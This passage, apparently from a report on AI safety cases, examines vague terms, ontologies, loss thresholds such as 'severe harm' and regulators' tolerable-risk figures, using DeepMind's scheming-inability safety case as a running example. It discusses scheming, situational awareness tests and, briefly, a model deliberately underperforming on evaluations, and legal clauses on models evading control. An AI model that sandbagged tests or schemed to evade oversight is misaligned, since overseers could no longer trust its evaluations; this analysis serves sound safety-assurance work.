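The example is plausible but invented, and Zhao does not measure how often reviewers make this mistake. German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and German engineers add a second word when they need to be specific. The robot in the previous example passed both of its reviews even though English has separate words for the two. Separate words make it easier for reviewers to ask the right question, but don't ensure that they ask it.

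### Words for likelihood

In its system cards (published accounts of a model's tests and risks), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" earlier in 2026 and "low" later. Readers can tell that the risk went up, but not by how much. They also have to guess whether "low" describes the probability of harm or a combination of its probability and severity.

People interpret words for probability very differently, even when they have agreed on the wording. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. As he recounted in 1964, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

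The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties its likelihood words to ranges of probability. In a larger study, reported in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences from the panel's reports. People generally read the words as probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range, which suggests that defining the words only at the front of a document is not enough.

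Fixed scales help only if readers know which scale the writer is using. The IPCC and American intelligence agencies attach different ranges to the same words:

| Phrase | IPCC | American intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

An American intelligence analyst would call a 60 percent chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". Both groups' scales are also too coarse at low probabilities for most safety claims. The IPCC's lowest category runs from 0 to 1 percent, so it covers both a chance of 1 in 200 and a chance of 1 in 10 million. Aircraft engineers have a scale for smaller probabilities, but they use "remote" for a failure with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, while intelligence analysts use it for a chance of 1 to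 5 percent.

### How an ontology works

A glossary can record all these meanings, but a person has to look them up and notice any conflict. An ontology puts the definitions in a form that a program can also use. It defines classes of things and usually constrains how they can relate to each other, so a program can check a particular safety case against those constraints.

OntoGSN (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) is an ontology for safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing arguments as diagrams. Its classes include goals, which are claims, and solutions, which refer to evidence. The relation "supported by" can run from a goal to another goal or to a solution, but it cannot start from a solution. A goal cannot support itself, and two goals cannot support each other.

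These constraints rule out goals that directly support themselves and pairs of goals that support each other, but they don't rule out longer circular arguments. If A supports B, B supports C and C supports A, the argument passes both checks. Detecting these longer circles requires another rule.

Missing information can go unnoticed because standard reasoning software for ontologies allows that a fact may be true even if nobody has entered it. If a safety claim has no stated period, the software treats the period as existing but unrecorded, and reports no error. To get a warning, a developer needs a different kind of check, such as a search for every claim without a stated period.

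### A small ontology for a safety claim

An ontology for the top-level claim needs only six classes: system configuration, setting, loss event, measure, period and probability. One constraint is that every claim must have an entry for each. Another covers how claims support each other. Claim A supports claim B on its own only if all of these are true:

- A covers the configuration in B.
- A covers the setting in B.
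- Every loss that would violate B would also violate A. If both use the same measure, the limit in A has to be the same or lower.
- A covers the whole period in B.
- The probability in A is no higher than the probability in B.

The RobotCorp team's failed attempt to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case shows how this test works. The two claims look like this:

| Part of the claim | Google DeepMind, the supplier | RobotCorp, the customer |
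|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with software and tools left unclear | Gemini 2.5 with RobotCorp's own software and permissions |
| Setting | Use inside Google | Product development at RobotCorp |
| Loss event | Severe harm from a misaligned model | Unacceptable harm from the coding agent |
| Measure | Over $1bn, as the outside reviewers assumed | Over $10m |
| Period | About four months, stated informally | Three months |
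| Probability | None | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

The outside reviewers, not DeepMind, chose the $1bn figure after looking at American law and British government guidance, because they could not review a claim about "severe harm" without knowing what the term meant. DeepMind's probability is also unclear. The paper's abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram of the argument states that the model "could not" cause it.

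Several rows fail the test, but the measure would be a problem even if all the others matched. The two limits differ by a factor of 100. For losses over the same period,

*P*(*L* > $10m) = *P*(*L* > $1bn) + *P*($10m < *L* ≤ $1bn).

The supplier's claim limits only the first term on the right. A $50m recall caused by a fault in the robots would violate RobotCorp's claim but not the supplier's. Even a proof that Gemini can never cause $1bn of harm would not rule out such a recall.

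A claim about a lower loss limit does support a claim about a higher one with the same probability. Any loss above $1bn is also above $10m, so the probability of losing more than $1bn can't be greater than the probability of losing more than $10m. A supplier that set a low limit could therefore help many more customers, though it would have to prove much more.

An extra assumption could link the two limits. Engineers sometimes assume that the probability of exceeding a loss falls as a power of its size, so that *P*(*L* > *x*) is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. Then

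*P*(*L* > $10m) = 100<sup>α</sup> × *P*(*L* > $1bn).

If a supplier had shown that the chance of a loss above $1bn was 1 in a million, the customer's figure would depend heavily on α:

| α | Chance of a loss above $10m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |

RobotCorp could accept the first figure but would have to reject the last. Evidence for α would have to come from outside the ontology, but RobotCorp can see from the failed check exactly which premise is missing.

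Older industries handle this with conditions of use. A company that sells a component for railway signals or cars lists the assumptions behind its safety claim and what the buyer must do to make them true. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same for their models and to list the known ways each model fails. They note that developers do not currently offer such documents. In the small ontology, each condition would be another entry, and a program could list those RobotCorp had not yet met.

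### "Basic situational awareness"

A vague term can also stop people from testing a claim at all. DeepMind argues in its safety case that a model needs both great stealth and "basic situational awareness" to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini lacks them. Situational awareness here means roughly that a model knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. Kapusta and colleagues use the same phrase for something desirable, the understanding of events that AI can give military commanders.

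DeepMind tested Gemini's situational awareness with eleven tasks. Six outside reviewers found that nine of them all tested whether the model could notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish a job. The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven tasks.

DeepMind never defined "basic", so it is hard to judge whether three tests are enough. Its paper divides situational awareness into knowing facts about language models, using those facts, and seeking new information, but does not specify how much of each counts as basic. A model might work out that it is running inside Google but never think of editing the file. Reviewers could disagree about whether that is basic awareness, and no result from the eleven tasks would settle the disagreement. The outside reviewers concluded that nobody could independently check whether the tasks covered the ability in the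 claim. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues add that the vagueness makes it possible to design or interpret tests to suit a desired conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues rate this problem as moderate because a definition could fix it. DeepMind could say, for instance, that a model has basic situational awareness if it correctly identifies its deployment in nine out of ten new sessions and changes its plans as a result. People could then test the claim, but they would still not know whether a model below that level is harmless. The reviewers found that the research DeepMind cites treats situational awareness as a matter of degree and does not establish a minimum for severe harm. They also point out that a careless employee could give a model the information it lacks. If the model deliberately did badly on the tests, a better definition would not help anyone detect it.

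### Existing standards and tools

Safety engineers have tried for years to standardise their terms. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1 defines terms for assurance and the relations between them, to give different groups of specialists a shared understanding. It does not cover assurance for services that a company runs and manages continuously. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because developers mostly sell access to models that they run on their own computers.

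*Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, published by the software standards consortium OMG, provides a common format for safety cases, including their terminology. A safety case writer can store terms and expressions in a package, group them by project or standard, and bind one package to another. RobotCorp could store Google's terms in one package and its own in another, then connect "severe harm" to "unacceptable harm". But the format allows formal definitions without requiring them, and it restricts only the type of package at each end of a binding. A program could accept the connection even though one term starts at $1bn and the other at $10m.

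*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) describes an ontology that comes with a library of ready-made queries and a link to a program many engineers already use to write safety cases. The ontology mainly describes the parts of an argument, so a query can find a claim whose support is unfinished. But it stores the wording of each claim as plain text, so the software has no definition of "no unacceptable risk" unless the author links that text to one held elsewhere.

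In their summary of their method, Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software could also check the meaning of claims. Language models could translate each claim into a knowledge graph, a network of things and relations, using terms from a standard ontology. A second program would then look for contradictions. Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, built such checks with answer set programming, a technique for finding which conclusions are consistent with a set of facts and rules.

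For example, one branch of a safety case might state that a coding agent has no internet access, while another relies on the agent downloading security updates. Given a rule that downloading requires internet access, the program can find the conflict, even if the statements are eighty pages apart. But the result depends on the language model's translation. If the model treats Google's "severe harm" and RobotCorp's "unacceptable harm" as the same, the program will find no conflict, and the mistake will be harder to see than before.

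The RobotCorp team thought their case needed this kind of analysis because the case combined AI evaluation, software, physical safety and several other specialisms. They recommended automated tools for the analysis but did not do it during their twelve-week project.

### Whether ontologies reduce error

A good test of an ontology would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with known faults, let only one group use the ontology, and count the faults each group found. Such evidence is hard to find for AI safety cases. Murugesan and colleagues write that their analysis gives developers and evaluators more confidence in a safety case. More confidence is a benefit only if fewer errors also remain, and a reviewer who trusts the software may look less carefully.

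There is better evidence that mismatched terms can be expensive. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after one program reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, an error of about 4.5 times. The teams had already agreed on metric units in a written specification, but the first program did not follow it. An automatic unit check might have saved the spacecraft, whereas another glossary probably would not have. This supports using ontologies that programs can enforce, at least for terms as simple as a unit of measurement.

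One argument against settling every term before anyone uses numbers is that people often discover a word is vague only when they try to measure what it describes. The outside reviewers noticed that "severe harm" was incomplete when they needed to know how large a loss the argument covered, and the RobotCorp team defined unacceptable harm while writing a numerical claim. A team that waited until every term was defined might miss problems that a rough calculation would have revealed in an afternoon.

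### Wrong definitions, upkeep and influence

People can agree on a definition that does not match what they care about. The outside reviewers measured severe harm by money, deaths and injuries, but in an appendix they also described mass surveillance, and the damage it does to privacy and democracy, as a category of severe harm. Under their definition, a system that let a government spy on everyone would cause no severe harm as long as few people were killed or injured and financial losses were small.

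A formal definition can be wrong in less obvious ways. The OntoGSN documentation makes the class "defeater" equivalent to "goal or solution". The intended meaning is presumably that a goal or a solution can serve as a defeater. But reasoning software applies definitions literally, so it would treat every claim and every piece of evidence in a safety case as a reason to doubt the case. Once someone notices the error, adding the condition that a defeater must challenge something would fix it.

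Somebody also has to keep the ontology up to date, because developers regularly give models new tools and new kinds of memory, and each can change what "the system" includes. An ontology that was accurate in spring may have no class for something a company releases in autumn. If a class changes, people have to review every safety case that uses it. Zhao's proposal has a different drawback, since Chinese authors would have to use two sets of terms for years, one for official titles and one for analysis. Zhao accepts that the new word may never catch on.

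Finally, whoever defines a term gains influence over the decisions that depend on it, and critics accuse developers of gaining influence this way when they write their own definitions of safety. DeepMind has not defined "severe harm", on the grounds that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers needed a definition before society had decided, so six people chose $1bn, and the RobotCorp team then used that figure to judge whether Google's claim was useful to a customer.

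## How large a loss counts as unacceptable

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its 2025 safety case. In another paper that spring, Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company had argued that society should decide which harms count as severe. They described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and classified only the extreme cases. They said that the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly severe and that a self-driving car crash is not, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes.

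The six outside reviewers replied in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that until society agrees on how large a loss is unacceptable, people can review DeepMind's argument only if DeepMind states what scale of harm it covers. They also objected that DeepMind gave no reason for leaving out smaller harms.

The reviewers have the better argument, because the two sides are discussing different decisions. Society can decide how much harm is acceptable, but only the developer knows which harms its own argument covers. The developer can limit that argument to losses above $1bn without claiming that a loss of $900m is acceptable. The remark about car crashes also confuses the size of a loss with its frequency. By that test, a $2bn outage would stop counting as severe if AI systems caused one every month.

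### Definitions compared

The reviewers based their definition of severe harm on New York's RAISE Act and a severity scale from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical and personnel security. The main text defines severe harm as losses above $1bn, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. The appendix defines it as more than $1bn of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and does not say the harm must come from a single incident.

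Read literally, the main text excludes an incident that kills 5,000 people but injures few others and costs little. Its range of deaths probably comes from the NPSA scale, where "severe" is one of several levels and covers 101 to 1,000 deaths. A threshold doesn't need the upper limit that a level on a scale does. The appendix avoids this problem, but a reader could take its wording to allow adding up deaths from separate accidents.

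Other definitions differ much more:

| Definition | Deaths | Injuries | Money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50, counted together with serious injuries | Counted together with deaths | More than $1bn of damage to, or loss of, property | One incident |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | One incident |
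| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Thousands, counted together with grave injuries | Counted together with deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not stated |
| NPSA scale, "severe", as the reviewers report it | 101–1,000 | Thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds of economic impact | One incident |
| RobotCorp, "unacceptable harm" | Any | More than one casualty | More than $10m | Harm over the lifetime of its products |

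The California wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law. The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the definitions the state had passed in 2025. The original New York bill set the threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended definition matches California's almost word for word, so the two laws are not independent evidence of how large a loss society considers unacceptable.

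OpenAI has also changed its figure. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred in 2023 to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals", which became "thousands" in 2025. The figure may change again, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI also uses the term "severe harm" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines systemic risk partly as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". The state laws also use "foreseeable and material". A reader has to check which figures go with the term in each document. A cyberattack that destroyed $50bn of property could be catastrophic under California law and still fall short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

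The figures in the state laws determine which risks large developers must cover in the frameworks they publish, not which losses are allowed. The same laws set a much lower threshold for other duties. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The reviewers reasonably used the $1bn disclosure threshold as a measure of severity, but it doesn't show that legislators consider smaller losses tolerable.

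### One incident or a running total

Suppose criminals use a model to steal $5,000 from each of 400,000 people. The thefts total $2bn, but they exceed a $1bn threshold for unacceptable loss only if the definition adds up losses across incidents.

Insurers calculate both. If *X*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *X*<sub>N</sub> are the losses from the incidents in a year, they estimate the probability that the largest one exceeds an amount ℓ, and also the probability that the sum does. Since losses cannot be negative,

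*P*(max *X*<sub>i</sub> > ℓ) ≤ *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> + ... + *X*<sub>N</sub> > ℓ).

A limit on total yearly losses is at least as strict as the same limit on single incidents. For example, a system that causes twelve losses of $100m a year exceeds a $1bn limit on the yearly total while staying within a $1bn limit per incident.

People can also disagree about what counts as one incident. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two planes were one "occurrence" or two. The policies paid up to about $3.5bn per occurrence. In 2004 two juries reached different answers for insurers with different policy wording. A similar dispute could arise if a computer worm entered 10,000 companies and cost each of them $200,000. A lawyer could call this one incident of $2bn or 10,000 small ones. A developer could settle this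 in advance by counting all losses from the same flaw, or from the same attacker within a set number of days, as one incident.

A limit on total losses becomes harder to meet as more people use a system. Self-driving software might cover 10 billion miles a year and kill 60 people in separate crashes, where human drivers would have killed 120. It would exceed a limit of 50 deaths a year despite halving the number of deaths. No single crash would come near a limit of 50 deaths per incident, even if the software were ten times as dangerous. A rate, such as deaths per 100 million miles, would distinguish the safe version from the dangerous one. But a rate needs a unit of use, and general-purpose models have no obvious equivalent of the mile.

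### Damage, lost business and transfers

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that it cost the British economy alone $2bn or more. They use the case to show that severe harm does not require stealth. It also shows that whether a loss counts as unacceptable can depend on which kinds of financial loss the definition includes.

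Most of that cost was lost business. The outage was severe under the reviewers' definition, which counts economic impact. The state laws count only damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. That might cover deleted data, but a court would have to decide whether it covers a week of cancelled flights. OpenAI counts economic damage and would include the flights, but $2bn is about a hundredth of its threshold.

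Estimates of lost business also depend on what the estimator subtracts. A factory that loses $10m of sales during an outage may recover $8m of them the next month. One estimator would record a loss of $10m and another a loss of $2m.

Some losses are also transfers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460m after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Much of that money went to the traders on the other side of the trades, so the economy lost much less than Knight's shareholders, who bore the whole loss. Ransoms and stolen funds are transfers too, but few people would leave them out of a safety claim. So a developer needs to state whose losses count, as well as how large they may be.

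### Deaths against money

Every definition in the table has one limit for deaths and another for money. Together, the two limits imply an exchange rate between deaths and money, whether or not anyone intended one.

Governments openly put a monetary value on preventing a death when they decide how much to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2m in 2023. The figure represents what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2m to prevent one death on average.

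The next table applies that value to the limits. For OpenAI, it uses 2,000 for "thousands" and $200bn for "hundreds of billions", the lowest natural readings.

| Definition | Deaths near the limit | Value of those deaths | Money limit | Money limit divided by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | 50 | $660m | $1bn | $20m |
| DeepMind's reviewers | 100 | $1.32bn | $1bn | $10m |
| OpenAI | 2,000 | $26.4bn | $200bn | $100m |
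| RobotCorp | 1 | $13.2m | $10m | $10m |

The last column would show $13.2m if a definition's two limits were equally strict by the official value. The reviewers' and RobotCorp's definitions come fairly close to that. In OpenAI's definition, a financial loss has to be almost eight times the official value of the deaths that would count as severe. OpenAI may consider deaths much worse than the official value implies, or it may have picked two round numbers.

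The thresholds are less consistent for injuries. The department values a serious injury at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.4m, but the state laws count the two equally. About 50 serious injuries, worth roughly $70m, therefore meet the same threshold as $1bn of lost property.

Separate limits can also miss a mixed loss. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900m of property stays below both limits in the state laws, but at the official value it amounts to about $1.4bn. One remedy is to convert everything into money and apply a single limit of $1bn. But then an incident that killed 70 people and damaged nothing would fall below the line, at $924m. A better rule adds up how much of each limit the incident uses:

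deaths/50 + property loss/$1bn > 1.

The mixed incident scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which exceeds the threshold. An incident that kills 51 people still exceeds it without any property damage. American radiation rules use a similar sum when several radioactive substances are present together.

The conversion depends on the official value of preventing a death, which varies between countries. Britain's transport department uses roughly £2m. At that value, the $1bn limit in the state laws corresponds to several hundred deaths, compared with about 76 at the American value. Both values come from decisions about small risks to many people, so they can help a road planner decide whether to build a crash barrier, but they are a poor guide to how bad it would be for a city to lose a tenth of its population in a week.

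### Causing a loss and contributing to it

The state laws cover risks that a developer's model "will materially contribute" to a loss, but neither law includes that phrase in its list of definitions. The original New York bill was narrower. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The rule for attributing losses can matter as much as the dollar figure. Suppose an attack on a power company would have had a 20 percent chance of success without a model and has a 30 percent chance with it. The attack succeeds and destroys $2bn of equipment. If the model's help never makes an attack less likely to succeed, the chance that it made the difference is

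(0.30 − 0.20)/0.30 ≈ 33 percent.

There are at least three ways to count the loss:

- If the model must probably have made the difference, the developer is responsible for nothing, since 33 percent is less than half.
- If the developer is responsible in proportion to that chance, its share is about $670m, which is below the $1bn limit.
- If any material contribution is enough, and a rise from 20 to 30 percent is material, the whole $2bn counts.

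Two reviewers could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether the developer's claim had failed.

The state laws partly settle the question with exclusions. Information from a model does not count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a well-chosen baseline, because a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. The exclusion applies only to information, not to what an agent does.

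The laws also limit which incidents count. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both the loss of life or property and one of these three kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum lists them as if each were a catastrophic risk by itself. If an AI coding agent had written CrowdStrike's faulty update by mistake, RobotCorp's definition would have covered the loss, but the two laws probably would not have, however large it was.

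### Harms without a figure

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of software that scored applicants for risk. Many fell into debt. A total of the money the state wrongly took back would leave out the discrimination and the years that parents spent under a false accusation. Identifying a single incident would also be hard.

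The state laws exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so they would not cover a federal agency's lawful use of a model to monitor people, however much privacy those people lost.

A developer can quantify some of these harms without assigning them a monetary value. For example, it could claim that there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that its system wrongly denies more than 10,000 people a legal entitlement for over a month. This is harder for harms such as the loss of a free press, where people disagree about what to count. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate ethical argument in which the developer weighs safety against values such as fairness and human autonomy, and the people affected or their representatives judge the trade-offs. This keeps such harms under consideration but cannot show whether they are below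 a limit.

### High or low

OpenAI sets a high threshold so that smaller losses don't take attention away from the most severe risks. In a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, it writes that it wants those risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safeguards also address many lesser harms.

A widely used threshold also makes risk estimates comparable, even when they disagree, because they refer to events of the same size. Stephen Casper, who worked on a study of AI-enabled terrorism at Harvard's Belfer Center, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group set its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, because AI laws already use those figures.

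A general-purpose model might also be unable to meet a low threshold. If hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, someone will probably die after following bad medical advice from it. RobotCorp can aim for no deaths because it controls what its robots do and where.

The main argument for low thresholds is that frequent small harms add up. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 2,000 people, an average of two deaths a year. Another kills one person a week in separate accidents. A safety case limited to severe harm in OpenAI's sense would cover the first system but not the second, even though the second kills 26 times as many people on average. Habli and colleagues criticise work on frontier safety cases for dealing almost exclusively with large-scale risks and leaving major gaps around harm to individuals, even as companies build general-purpose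 models into cars and medical products.

Older industries treat even a single death as severe. In the vehicle standard ISO 26262, the highest severity class covers life-threatening or fatal injuries, even to one person. Habli and colleagues also trace how British industries adopted safety cases after particular disasters. The railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire, which killed 31 people, and the Clapham rail crash, which killed 35. High-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72. None of these disasters killed enough people to count as severe harm under the definition that DeepMind's reviewers used.

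The two kinds of threshold can be used together. In the state laws, a $1bn loss determines which risks a developer must plan for, while a single injury can be enough to require a report. A safety case could likewise set limits at several points on its exceedance curve, including some well below $1bn, a loss that Barrett and colleagues consider far larger than many customers would accept.

Small losses are also easier to learn from. If a developer claims that its system will cause at most two losses a year above $1m, a few years of records can show that the claim was wrong. A claim about losses of $200bn could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and decades could pass before an actual loss provided any evidence of the error.

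## What probability is tolerable, and who decides

Even when a safety claim specifies a loss of $1bn over one year, someone still has to decide how low the probability of that loss must be, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. Regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft chose their figures decades ago. Writers on AI risk often quote these figures, but each one came from evidence or a political decision about a single industry.

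### Britain's limits on individual risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. The regulator rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. People may run a tolerable risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that someone keeps it under review and as low as is reasonable. A broadly acceptable risk is one that most people would ignore in daily life. For the risk of death to one person, the boundaries are:

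| Yearly risk of death | Region |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable for both |

The two upper limits come from earlier guidance on nuclear power stations, which the regulator wrote after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that it publish its thinking on risk. The limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, so most industries stay far below them. In 1999–2000 a British construction worker had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying at work, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers.

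The 1 in 1 million boundary comes from a comparison with the ordinary risk of dying. Averaged over a lifetime, a person has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in any year, and an extra risk of 1 in 1 million raises that chance by one part in 10,000.

A company that meets the limits also has a legal duty to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a chemical company has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people, and a safety measure would halve that chance. On average, the measure would prevent 50 × 1/20,000 = 0.0025 deaths a year, a benefit worth £5,000 a year if preventing one death is worth £2m. The company could not reject the measure merely because it cost £8,000 a year, more than the benefit, but it could reject it if it cost £500,000 a year.

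This duty may suit AI better than the limits do, because developers can often use rough risk models to rank safeguards even when the estimates of total risk are unreliable. To judge whether a safeguard's cost was disproportionate, a developer would still need to know roughly how much it reduced risk in absolute terms. HSE usually avoids this difficulty by expecting companies to follow established good practice, whatever their risk estimates show, but the frontier AI industry has had little time to establish any.

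Other regulators and industries have adopted the framework. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, links its decisions to it. The limits are meant as guidelines to be used with common sense, but people do not always use them that way. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, consultants who work with the limits, complain of this in the title of their conference paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

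### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power and left the regulator to define the term. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the regulator, by then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), began to put numbers on it. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how an expert advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980 and the commissioners adopted a final policy in 1986.

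The policy sets two numerical objectives for each plant. For an average person living within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit under the first objective is about 1 in 2 million per year.

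The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because they thought it low enough that people near a plant would have "no special concern". They did not claim that a larger share would be a significant risk. The figure is therefore a judgement about what should reassure those people, expressed as a fraction of risks that statisticians could already measure.

The advisory committee had also compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from coal plants killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. This method needs an alternative that provides the same benefit, as coal does for nuclear power, and a general-purpose model has a different alternative for every use.

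Two features of the goals make them hard to apply to AI. In 1983 the commissioners left out sabotage because they had no basis for measuring its risk, but deliberate misuse is a large part of the risk from frontier AI. The cancer objective also does not depend on how many people live near a plant, as the advisory committee pointed out, so a plant near a city could meet it as easily as one in a desert.

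In 1990 the commissioners wrote that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as requirements for licensing a plant, even though its pumps and valves had known failure rates.

### One in a billion per flight hour

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a large aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The figure started from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the next two steps. Regulators aimed for less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, and they assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Each condition then gets

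1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

The assumption of 100 such conditions matters as much as the record. If an aircraft had 500 and each only just met the limit, its systems could cause an accident every 2 million hours.

Regulators do not use the figure where they cannot estimate a probability. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exempts some emergency evacuation equipment because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by requiring a tested way to shut a model down without estimating how likely anyone is to need it.

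The same failure rate per hour also leads to more failures when software runs in many copies. A million copies of an AI agent running all year would log 8.76 billion hours. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, they would cause about nine catastrophes a year.

### Plotting frequency against deaths

A limit on one person's risk does not show how many people could die in the same accident, so safety engineers use an FN-curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis gives *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. This is an exceedance curve for deaths, but with frequencies instead of probabilities; the two are almost equal when accidents are rare. A regulator can set a limit by drawing a line across the plot, and a site meets the limit if its whole curve stays below that line.

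HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit is based on the risk that the British government accepted from existing oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on that risk, and ministers decided it was just tolerable after improvements.

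Dutch guide values are much lower. Staatsblad (2004), the Dutch official gazette, defines "group risk" through the yearly probabilities that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die because they were near a site when an accident happened. Its guide values were 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 billion, respectively. They lie on the line *F* = 10<sup>−3</sup>/*N*<sup>2</sup>, where *F* is the yearly probability of at least *N* deaths. For 50 deaths, the line gives 1 in 2.5 million. The British figure for 50 deaths is 500 times as high.

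The gap depends on the size of the accident. Britain's criterion is a single point, but analysts commonly extend it with the line *F* = 10<sup>−2</sup>/*N*:

| Deaths, at least | British line, per year | Dutch guide value, per year | British divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
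| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer on the British line and a hundred times rarer on the Dutch line. The Dutch line therefore treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as far worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The American advisory committee's trial goals of 1980 gave large accidents a little extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

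In practice the two countries differed less than their figures in the table. The British figure is a ceiling, and a company below it still has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the Netherlands, a local authority could approve a site that exceeded the Dutch values if it gave its reasons. The Netherlands replaced the 2004 decree with a new environmental law in 2024. Some British sites also exceeded the British criterion. Officials later estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites could have an accident harming 50 or more people more often than once in 5,000 years.

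### Borrowing a number for AI

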